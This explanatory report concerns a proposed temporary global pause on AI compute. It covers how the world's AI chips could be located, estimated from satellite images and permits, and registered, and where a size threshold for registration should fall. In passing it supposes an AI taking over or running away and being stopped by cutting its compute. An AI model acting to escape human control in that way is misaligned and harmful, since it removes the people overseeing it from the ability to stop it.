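# Locating and registering the world's AI compute for a temporary global pause

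## What is the proposed compute pause, and what would it have to do?

A compute pause is a temporary, worldwide cut of 90 percent or more in the computing power available for artificial intelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in January 2025 that the world build the ability to do this in advance and use it only if AI became dangerous. The machines would stay where they are, idle, for one to two years. This would require someone to find most of the world's AI chips, list them and get their owners to turn them off.

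### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, but Google makes TPUs, Amazon makes Trainium and Huawei makes Ascend. Each chip mostly multiplies and adds numbers, performing a vast number of these operations at once. Operators wire thousands of chips together into clusters that work on a single job. "Compute" means the combined capacity of such chips.

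Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text, code or images and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output gets better. In a later phase of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust the weights toward whatever worked. Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Many chips can do either job, so an inspector who finds a cluster does not yet know what its owner uses it for.

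Computing work is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts one H100e at about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100e. The measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same H100e total may not be equally useful for training.

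In a hypothetical run, 100,000 H100e working for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 6×10^26 operations. The same run would take 900 days with a tenth of the chips and almost 25 years with a hundredth.

Compute is easier to count than other inputs to AI, such as code, expertise and ideas. Anyone can copy code in seconds without removing the original, and researchers take their expertise with them when they move. Chips are physical objects, and a small number of companies make the good ones. A cluster big enough for work on frontier models (the most capable at a given date) also needs a building and a great deal of electricity. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips each year, so a fixed number of H100e does not correspond to a fixed level of AI capability.

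### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) replies to critics from the AI safety community. His term d/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up the technologies that protect people, without giving more power to a central authority. The critics granted that this might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but said that someone also has to slow down the dangerous work if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three.

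His preferred answer was legal liability, first for users of AI, then for the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. He would support a pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak, but in January 2025 he did not say that he was. The goal would be to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. He pointed to existing proposals for doing this by registering hardware and verifying its location.

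People would spend the time building defenses against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation, the routes by which an AI might take over. Buterin writes that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for this ratio, and he assumes that the world would go into wartime mode once the chips were off. The pause would achieve little if governments spent the year arguing over when to turn them back on.

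His first reason for preferring this design is that the capability does little harm to developers until someone uses it. That seems mostly right for a register. Owners would have to do some paperwork, accept some inspection, and reveal holdings they may regard as commercial or military secrets, but they could keep working.

He argues next that a target of 90 to 99 percent, covering only industrial hardware, avoids what he calls a "dystopian effort" to put kill switches in consumer laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. The target deliberately leaves out one to ten percent because the last few chips would take the most coercion to reach. But several critics of Plan A have called this kind of regulation Orwellian or a global panopticon. Under Plan A, the United States and China would both know where all the chips are, so that neither could cheat on a deal to regulate AI. Scott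 Alexander responds to these critics in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Much of that argument will depend on which hardware counts as industrial. Leaving out one to ten percent also creates a gap, because chips could accumulate in a small country that nobody pressures.

The third reason is that a cut in total compute is robust to changes in how people build AI. Buterin thought that SB-1047, a California bill, was too closely tied to the AI of its time because its rules applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained a state-of-the-art model for a reported $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 moved spending from training to inference. A cut in total compute would limit both training and inference. He argues that quality has depended heavily on available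 compute across several generations of AI, especially in the early versions of a new approach.

He also thinks cutting compute could help humans stop a runaway AI. With ten to a hundred times less compute, the AI might lose a fast-moving fight against them. This would be more demanding than slowing research, because the cut would have to happen very quickly.

Another way to enforce a stop is to build chips that run only while they keep receiving periodic signatures from international bodies. From here on, this report covers registration and location, which don't need such chips but also lack a protection that Buterin values. He warns that a shutdown that relies on legal force is much more likely to slide into exemptions for militaries and others. He made a related argument in reply to a critic who called the plan naive without military enforcement, according to Coinlive, which relayed the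 exchange from the news site PANews. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it less difficult than other pauses because the enforcement is in the hardware. He argued that the hard decisions would be made before the crisis, and that a defector would need months to make new chips, when it could otherwise quietly flip some switches. A register alone doesn't provide this protection, because a government can list every chip it has and still leave them running.

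Buterin wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with export controls, and with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a cap. A register would be almost unworkable without equal limits, because no country is likely to disclose its chips so that a rival can switch them off.

He writes that liability and the pause are both "only temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

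### A halt to construction is something else

In a post on X on December 16, 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on building data centers that power what he called an unregulated sprint to develop AI (post reproduced in Futurism's *If We Don't Get It*). He was probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025).

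Buterin weighed in the next day. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, presented his post as a rebuff, but it reads more like a list of pros and cons. energys@Brenda (2026), in *Vitalik*, quoted its opening lines. In favor of a moratorium: "slowdown gud". Against it: a "pause button" would be more useful, meaning the ability to cut compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at some more critical moment. He also thought a moratorium easy to get around. On the other hand, he welcomed a discussion about separating very large clusters from consumer AI hardware, a point that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also picked up. (The one to two years are the length of the outage. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use* wrongly gives them as the time it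 would take to make the cut.)

Sanders has since turned the call into a bill. According to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centers until national safeguards are in place, and ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries that lack them. The moratorium would apply to new data centers, Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Local politics has moved the same way. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Sanders welcomed a moratorium in Denver in February 2026, and on November 3 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026).

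A compute pause would leave construction alone until the critical moment, then take away nearly all existing AI compute at once, in every country that has much of it. A halt to construction would limit growth but leave existing data centers running, so a developer with a large cluster could go on training on it. Unless the law forbade it, owners could also replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings.

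The two measures also require different knowledge. Local officials can enforce a building ban without knowing who owns which chips, because builders have to apply to them for permits. An authority that wants to switch off existing compute has to know where it is, who owns it and how much there is. A global pause also needs at least the main holders of compute to agree, whereas a single legislature can start a national moratorium.

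A government could do both, and Buterin has become more favorable to the halt. Frances reports a post of November 8, 2026, in which he called a slowdown in "compute hyper-scaling" "quite net good". He estimated that algorithms are improving fast enough for existing data centers to achieve in four years or less what a larger build-out would achieve in two. He considers that delay short, and thinks the world can use it to strengthen its defenses against cyberattacks and biological risks. In his view, science would lose much less than a year for each year that AI slows, since many other things hold research back. But his point about algorithms is also an argument against the pause, because developers would keep finding better methods while the chips sat idle and might restart well ahead of where they stopped.

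A newer proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would leave the chips on. AI companies would disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and the companies would then move most of their compute away from research on more capable models and toward customers and safety work. In an example disclosure, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. Larsen and Dean would cap the capabilities share at 15 percent, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up as AI improves AI) by a year. This should be far less disruptive than a shutdown because customers would keep their service. But auditors would have to determine what the chips are doing, which is harder than checking that they are off. Larsen and Dean, like Buterin,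 see the year as time to set up something more durable.

### What a pause built on a register has to achieve

Before the world's AI compute can be paused, someone has to find the chips. The main measure of this is coverage, the share of that compute that a database or register accounts for. Coverage is measured by capacity, so one giant site can count for more than hundreds of small ones.

Once chips are found, they have to go on an official register that records their owner, location, type and quantity. The entries have to stay accurate as owners sell, move and replace their hardware. Chips that should be on the register but are missing from it are undeclared compute, whether someone hid them or a clerk lost track of them.

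The owners then have to stop running their compute, and others have to be able to see that they have. Every exemption counts against the target, even easily defended ones such as those for hospitals, and so does every registered cluster that a government secretly keeps running.

Finally, substitutes for the registered chips must provide little computing power. The register deliberately excludes gaming graphics cards and cryptocurrency-mining machines, and factories can make new AI chips during the pause.

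These conditions combine to leave less room for error than the round numbers suggest. If *c* is coverage, *s* is the share of registered compute that actually stops, and *r* is the compute added by substitutes as a share of the original stock, then the share still running is 1 − *cs* + *r*. With 95 percent coverage and 95 percent compliance, 9.75 percent of the stock keeps running even without substitutes such as gaming cards, so the pause only just achieves the 90 percent cut at the lower end of Buterin's range. A 99 percent cut, at the upper end, requires coverage and compliance of about 99.5 percent each, with almost no substitutes. A register with ordinary gaps might therefore meet the lower target, but the higher one allows hardly any error, exemptions or cheating.

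A pause would have to slow AI enough to matter, and even if it met its target for cutting compute, that would depend a good deal on who held the remaining chips. For every million H100e in the world, a 90 percent cut leaves 100,000, the size of the cluster in the hypothetical training run above. Those chips would do little for frontier AI if they belonged to thousands of small owners running finished models on them, but a single developer with all of them could complete the run in the same 90 days.

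## How much of the world's AI compute sits in large, known data centers?

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a public database of large AI data centers covered 45 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Idling every site in the database would therefore fall far short of a 90 percent cut. But more than half of the missing compute probably belongs to large companies that know where it is, so a mandatory register could start with much more complete information than a researcher can get from satellite images.

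### Located, owned or only sold

Outsiders know which buildings house some of the world's AI chips. They know which company owns a larger share, and for the rest they know only that a manufacturer sold them. The first two shares can't be added together, because most of the chips with a known location also have a known owner.

The share with a known location has risen quickly. When Epoch launched the database in November 2025, it held 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, or about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Coverage reached 26 percent on March 31, 2026 (Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*) and 44 percent across 86 sites in September (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), but gained only one more point by early November. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that Epoch has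 to find a lot of new compute just to keep the percentage steady, and the staff of a register would have the same problem.

Epoch warns that many data centers are under 100 megawatts (MW) and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Some of the gap also comes from how Epoch selects sites. Its analysts mostly look for the biggest sites first, and with some exceptions they leave out data centers that opened before 2024. The database may therefore be missing an older Google or Microsoft building full of AI chips, even if the building is well known.

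Ownership is more concentrated. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding some smaller cloud companies and the AI developer xAI brings the share with a named owner to about 78 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives this as 15.7 million chips out of 20.2 million, but Epoch's figures are in H100e, not individual chips. Of the other 4.5 million H100e, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

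Epoch estimated who owns the 15.7 million from financial data and didn't track the chips themselves, so Koopmanschap and Barten overstate the method when they say Epoch "traced" them. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes using analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers, then adjusting the result against their capital spending. The estimates are good enough to decide which companies to write to first, but they don't show inspectors where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts location outside the scope of the project.

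Epoch also credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the compute they use. This way of counting is convenient for a pause, because whoever runs the hardware can turn it off regardless of who rents it.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's total AI compute from manufacturers' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. It covers the five main chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before anyone plugs them in, and it doesn't subtract retired ones.

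The total of 20.2 million H100e dates from the end of 2025 and is now out of date. Manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of that year, going by the breakdown in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, they would have shipped roughly 22 million more in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the stock to about 42 million H100e at the end of September.

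This extrapolation agrees fairly well with other figures. Google's chips accounted for 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so the same growth rate predicts 1.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for that quarter is 2 million. There is some evidence that growth has slowed, though Epoch doesn't find it statistically significant. If quarterly sales had only doubled over a year, the stock would still be about 40 million, and the error in the starting figure matters more than this possible slowdown.

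### Estimating a site's capacity from the outside

Epoch's analysts usually begin their search for a data center with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large, freshly cleared area, and recognized the buildings on it as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

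From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by the cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, the rows of diesel backup generators, and the electrical substation nearby. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that they are difficult to cool without large outdoor fans. In China the substation is often in its own building, but analysts can still identify it by the cables coming out.

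Permits add details that satellite images can't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally has to apply for an air-quality permit, and the application states the number and power of the generators. Operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total power is a second measure of the site's size. This measure is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup than they would need to run at their peak. Permits can also be out of date, and many local governments don't put them online.

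The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into IT power. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead is there because the cooling system also has to deal with heat from lighting and power supplies. To get from power to chips, analysts need to know or guess the type of chip:

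*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)*

The overhead here covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips. Epoch uses an overhead of 1.74 for many servers. The last step converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e).

Suppose that analysts count 60 chillers, each able to remove 2 MW of heat. Together they provide 120 MW of cooling, enough for 100 MW of IT power with a cooling overhead of 1.2. If each chip draws 1.2 kW, or about 2.1 kW with its share of the other equipment, the building can support about 48,000 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that is 120,000 H100e.

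In theory, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's prediction. Epoch has found the model's results to be between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, but it tuned the model on those same values, so this is a fairly easy test. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

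The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

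The factor of 1.4 leaves out the further error from misidentifying the type of chip, which Epoch often has to infer from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter. If the imaginary building above held Huawei chips like those at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, its 100 MW would support only about 48,000 H100e.

These errors are tolerable for locating compute, because a 500 MW site would still be recognizable as a large data center. But they are too large for checking a declaration, since an owner could leave a fifth of a cluster off the register and still be within the margin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as one independent check among several, alongside permits and company statements, and that seems about right.

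### The largest sites and the split by country

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had listed 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The five largest by IT power are all in the United States.

| Data center | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
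|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100e, around 12 percent of a world stock of 42 million. These figures can change quickly. Days earlier, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, and a single update then raised its estimate by 363,000 H100e.

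The split by country is less certain than the list of sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China 15 percent, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which draws on Epoch's database of chip clusters, puts the United States at 77.6 percent and China at 10.8 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe at about 5 percent.

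China's share looks smaller when measured by what companies own. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. The difference is probably partly because Pilz and colleagues had little information about Google's chips, which Google hardly publicizes. Leaving out a large American stock makes everyone else's share look bigger. China's share has also been falling.

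By the cluster figures, the United States and China together have 88 to 90 percent of the compute. If both shut down all of it, with no exemptions, they would only just reach Buterin's lower target. Other countries would have to join, and some of them are building very large sites. Epoch AI projects that the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates will have 2 million H100e by January 2028, more than Colossus 2 has today. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia already had about 280,000 in the spring of 2026. Epoch's list names no owner for the chips there, so a registrar could find the site easily and still not know whom to contact.

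### China's sites

Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in Epoch's database in September 2026. Epoch sets a lower size threshold outside the United States for better balance, so smaller Chinese sites don't fully explain the low count.

Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn about a data center without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, and dates the opening of each building from images. Building 1 was running by June 2025, when colored streaks on some of its cooling fans suggested that they were turning. In March 2026, water vapor appeared to be condensing above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4, where there was still a crane. By May, the crane work was finished, Building 4's fans were turning, and cars were parked in front. Building 5 opened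 in August. Epoch leaves out a zone on the north side of the campus because it lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

The estimate of the compute inside is more of a guess. Epoch assumes that the buildings hold two models of Huawei's Ascend chip and that about 76 percent of the server racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If Huawei has filled a larger share of its racks than that, the estimate is too low. In November, Epoch estimated that the campus had 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2. With the newer figure for Colossus 2, it has between 5 and 6 percent.

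Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which Epoch estimates at about 130,000 H100e, and the site at Horinger together account for less than a fifth of the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch attributed to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. Their share of what China has now must be even smaller. So Epoch's coverage of China is well below its average for the world.

China's national total is better established. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 EFLOPS (788×10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers) for June 2025, and a forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year from the market researcher IDC. An H100 runs at about half its 8-bit speed on 16-bit numbers, so the forecast corresponds to a little over a million H100e, close to Epoch's estimate. The agreement may be partly luck, because Epoch counts no Chinese designer except Huawei and the official figure may include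 other kinds of hardware. Still, a Chinese declaration of only, say, 300,000 H100e for the end of 2025 would not have been believable.

Press reports help locate some data centers. Insiders told Bloomberg that DeepSeek wants to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips in a site under construction in Inner Mongolia, as TechNode (2026) relayed. By Epoch's conversion for the same chip at Horinger, that would be nearly 80,000 H100e, about as much as the whole Horinger campus has now. The plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Learning about such a site before it opens is useful, but a register can't rely on insiders talking to reporters.

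### How deep a cut the known compute allows

Leaving aside substitutes such as gaming cards, the cut is coverage times the share of covered compute that stops. If every site in Epoch's database shut down, the world's AI compute would fall by 45 percent. At the ends of Epoch's interval, the cut would be 30 or 78 percent, so even the highest figure misses the target. With a stock of 42 million H100e, about 23 million would keep running. That is more than the world had at the end of 2025, so shutting down every publicly located AI data center would set the world's compute back by less than a year.

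Idling all compute that has a named owner would do much better, cutting about 78 percent if the shares from the end of 2025 still hold. The percentage may be a little higher now, since the hyperscalers' share was growing.

| What stops completely | Cut | Still running (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Every site in the public database | 45% | 23 |
| Everything with a named owner | 78% | 9.4 |
| The same, plus all Chinese-owned compute | 83% | 7.0 |
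| Buterin's lower target | 90% | 4.2 |
| Buterin's upper target | 99% | 0.4 |

To get from 78 to 90 percent, an authority would have to find and idle about 5.2 million of the 9.4 million H100e without a named owner, or 55 percent of them. To reach 99 percent, it would need to idle about 8.9 million, or 96 percent. If China idled everything its companies own, the authority would need to idle only 40 percent of the remaining compute to reach 90 percent, but still 94 percent to reach 99 percent. The owners of that compute range from small cloud companies to unknown parties.

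As the stock of AI compute grows, these percentages stay the same, but the amount of compute that has to be found increases. At the end of 2025, a 90 percent cut required 2.5 million H100e from owners that Epoch couldn't name. By September 2026, it required 5.2 million. At the density of the five largest sites, 100 MW of IT power supports roughly 110,000 H100e, so 5.2 million would fill almost 50 data centers of that size, or nearly 500 of 10 MW each. Older or slower chips would fill even more buildings.

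All of this assumes that the known owners stop completely. If they idle only 95 percent of their compute, because of exemptions or cheating, their share of the cut falls from 78 to 74 percent of the world's AI compute. The authority would then need to idle 73 percent of the unattributed compute to reach the lower target. It could not reach the upper target, because idling every other chip in the world would bring the total to only 96 percent. Each of the five sites in the table of data centers has more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, so exempting any one of them would also make a 99 percent cut impossible.

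## Where should the line between industrial and consumer hardware run?

A register meant to support a 90 percent cut in the world's compute could probably leave out clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100e, roughly what fits in a 1 MW room. Even a powerful home workstation is hundreds of times smaller than that. One detailed draft treaty sets the line much lower, at 16 H100e, because it is meant to prevent dangerous training altogether, which is harder than reducing total compute. Lawmakers also have to choose what to measure, and the measures they have tried so far cover quite different machines.

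### Chips, clusters, megawatts and product labels

US export controls mostly look at one chip at a time. Their main unit is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. Under a rule of January 2026, officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and normally refuse anything faster, according to the Compute Law Blog. (The blog lists the H100 among the faster chips, but it is under both limits.)

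A limit per chip is simple to apply, since a seller only has to know which model it is selling. Astral Codex Ten notes that the same policy requires chipmakers to have an outside lab confirm that their chips are no faster than reported. But a limit per chip ignores how many chips a buyer has. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders by three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are very good at inference but were mostly exempt from the controls at the time. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's speed, so the orders came to nearly 200,000 H100e.

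*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies its threshold to the whole cluster instead. It would require monitoring of any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the computing limit, as would a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips. The memory limit covers chips like the H20, 14 of which would exceed it even though their combined speed is only about 2 H100e.

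President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also set its line for whole clusters, but about 3,000 times higher. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data center that had networking above 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), draws the line mainly by electrical power. It covers sites that have a peak load above 20 MW and can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. Two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kW at full load, far more than a rack of ordinary web servers. Adjacent sites under common control count as one. The bill would ban upgrades as well as new construction.

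It would also cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", with no minimum size or definition of scale, so sites below 20 MW could be covered too. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) leaves this clause out of its summary. It also describes a New York bill that would stop permits for any data center capable of using 20 MW, whether or not the data center has AI chips.

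Power is the easiest measure to check from outside, but a poor measure of compute. If a sixth of the electricity goes to cooling and other overhead, a site just under 20 MW could hold about 18,000 H100e of current chips.

The simplest test is the one in US export rules, which have treated chips more leniently if they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". Before 2025, IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls* recommended keeping this distinction for the time being, because chip designers would find ways around any precise technical definition. According to the paper, the distinction's main weakness was that gaming cards could also be useful for AI. Chinese workshops were reportedly refitting them with more memory for AI work, and high-end gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center chips.

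The best choice for a register is probably a total per cluster that counts only data-center chips, with power as an external check. This would miss large collections of gaming cards, which might need their own rule.

### Familiar machines on the scale

Nvidia's RTX 5070 is the most common graphics card on the gaming platform Steam, used by about 9 percent of its users, according to Hackaday (2026). Measured by speed on 8-bit numbers, it equals about a tenth of an H100e. A workstation with four top-end graphics cards has about 2 H100e. For the larger machines in the table, we assume the same density as in the five biggest data centers, about 1,100 H100e per MW of IT power.

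| Machine | H100e | Over MIRI's line? | Over 20 MW? | Over the 2023 order's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| Workstation | 2 | No | No | No |
| University cluster of 300 H100s | 300 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 MW room | 1,100 | Yes | No | No |
| 100 MW site | 110,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The university cluster and the 1 MW room are the difficult cases. Under the Sanders bill, both might still count as running AI "at scale". Neither adds much to the world's total compute, but there could be thousands of such sites.

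### How low the line has to go

A lower line raises coverage but brings in many more owners. A 90 percent cut can leave up to 4.2 million H100e running, and a 99 percent cut can leave up to 420,000. The table shows roughly how many clusters just below the line would be enough to make the cut fail, even if an authority found and stopped everything above it. The prices are based on MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

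| Line (H100e) | Cost of a cluster that size | Clusters that would defeat a 90% cut | Clusters that would defeat a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 260,000 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 4,200 | 420 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 420 | 42 |
| 50,000 | $1.6 billion | 84 | 9 |

The 2023 order's line would be too high. Only 84 data centers of about 45 MW each would be enough to prevent a 90 percent cut, and many data centers are under 100 MW. A line of 10,000 H100e is doubtful for the same reason.

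With the line at 1,000 H100e, the cut would fail only if there were more than 4,000 rooms just under it, or a larger number of smaller ones. That seems unlikely but possible, since outsiders don't know how the 9.4 million H100e without a named owner are divided up. A 99 percent cut would need a lower line, because 420 rooms just under 1,000 H100e would be enough to make it fail, and that many could easily exist.

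Setting the line at 16 H100e could create much more work than setting it at 1,000. If all the compute without a named owner were in clusters of 16 H100e, the register would need almost 590,000 entries for it, compared with 9,400 if it were all in clusters of 1,000. The real numbers would be smaller because many clusters are larger, but the difference would still be great.

Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the line at 16 chips knowing it would be hard to enforce, and still say it might have to drop to 8.

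Their reason is that the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. The draft would also leave most individuals alone, since few own hardware worth $500,000.

A line at 1,000 H100e would give up much of this protection. In a year, a cluster just below it could perform about 3×10^25 FLOP at the same efficiency. That is ten times what Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, and about 5 percent of the hypothetical frontier run of 6×10^26 FLOP. A developer might reach a higher total by training across several such clusters. A line at this level is acceptable if the aim is to slow the frontier for a year or two, but not if it is to stop everyone from training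 a model as good as those of 2025.

### The fear for home computers

Several critics of Plan A expect chip rules to eventually cover computers in people's homes. Plan A is what AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One Astral Codex Ten reader, who had built a home computer from old server parts, pointed out that high-end chips keep getting cheaper until hobbyists can afford them. The reader would accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if home computers didn't eventually become powerful enough to be covered too.

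Another reader predicted that chipmakers would design a product just under the limit, that it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would keep widening the rules in response until they covered nearly every computer.

After the United States tightened its export rules in 2023, Nvidia released a slightly slower version of its top gaming card for China. Those rules set limits per chip. Limiting the total computing power of a cluster instead removes most of the incentive to use slower chips, because a buyer needs more of them and ends up with the same total.

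The wording of MIRI's draft gives the critics a stronger argument. It can count hardware that wasn't made for AI if people can repurpose it, and it treats chips in the same place as one set. An RTX 5070 has 12 GB of memory, so 107 gaming PCs in a school's computer lab or an esports hall would exceed the memory limit. The draft surely isn't meant to require inspections of such places, and counting only data-center chips would exclude them.

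Defenders of chip rules reply that the line can be set far above consumer hardware. A line at 1,000 H100e is 500 times the workstation in the table and 10,000 times the gaming PC. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time without much intrusion, and gave the example of the number of rodent hairs permitted in apple butter. The gap between the two kinds of hardware may also widen. IAPS estimated that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035.

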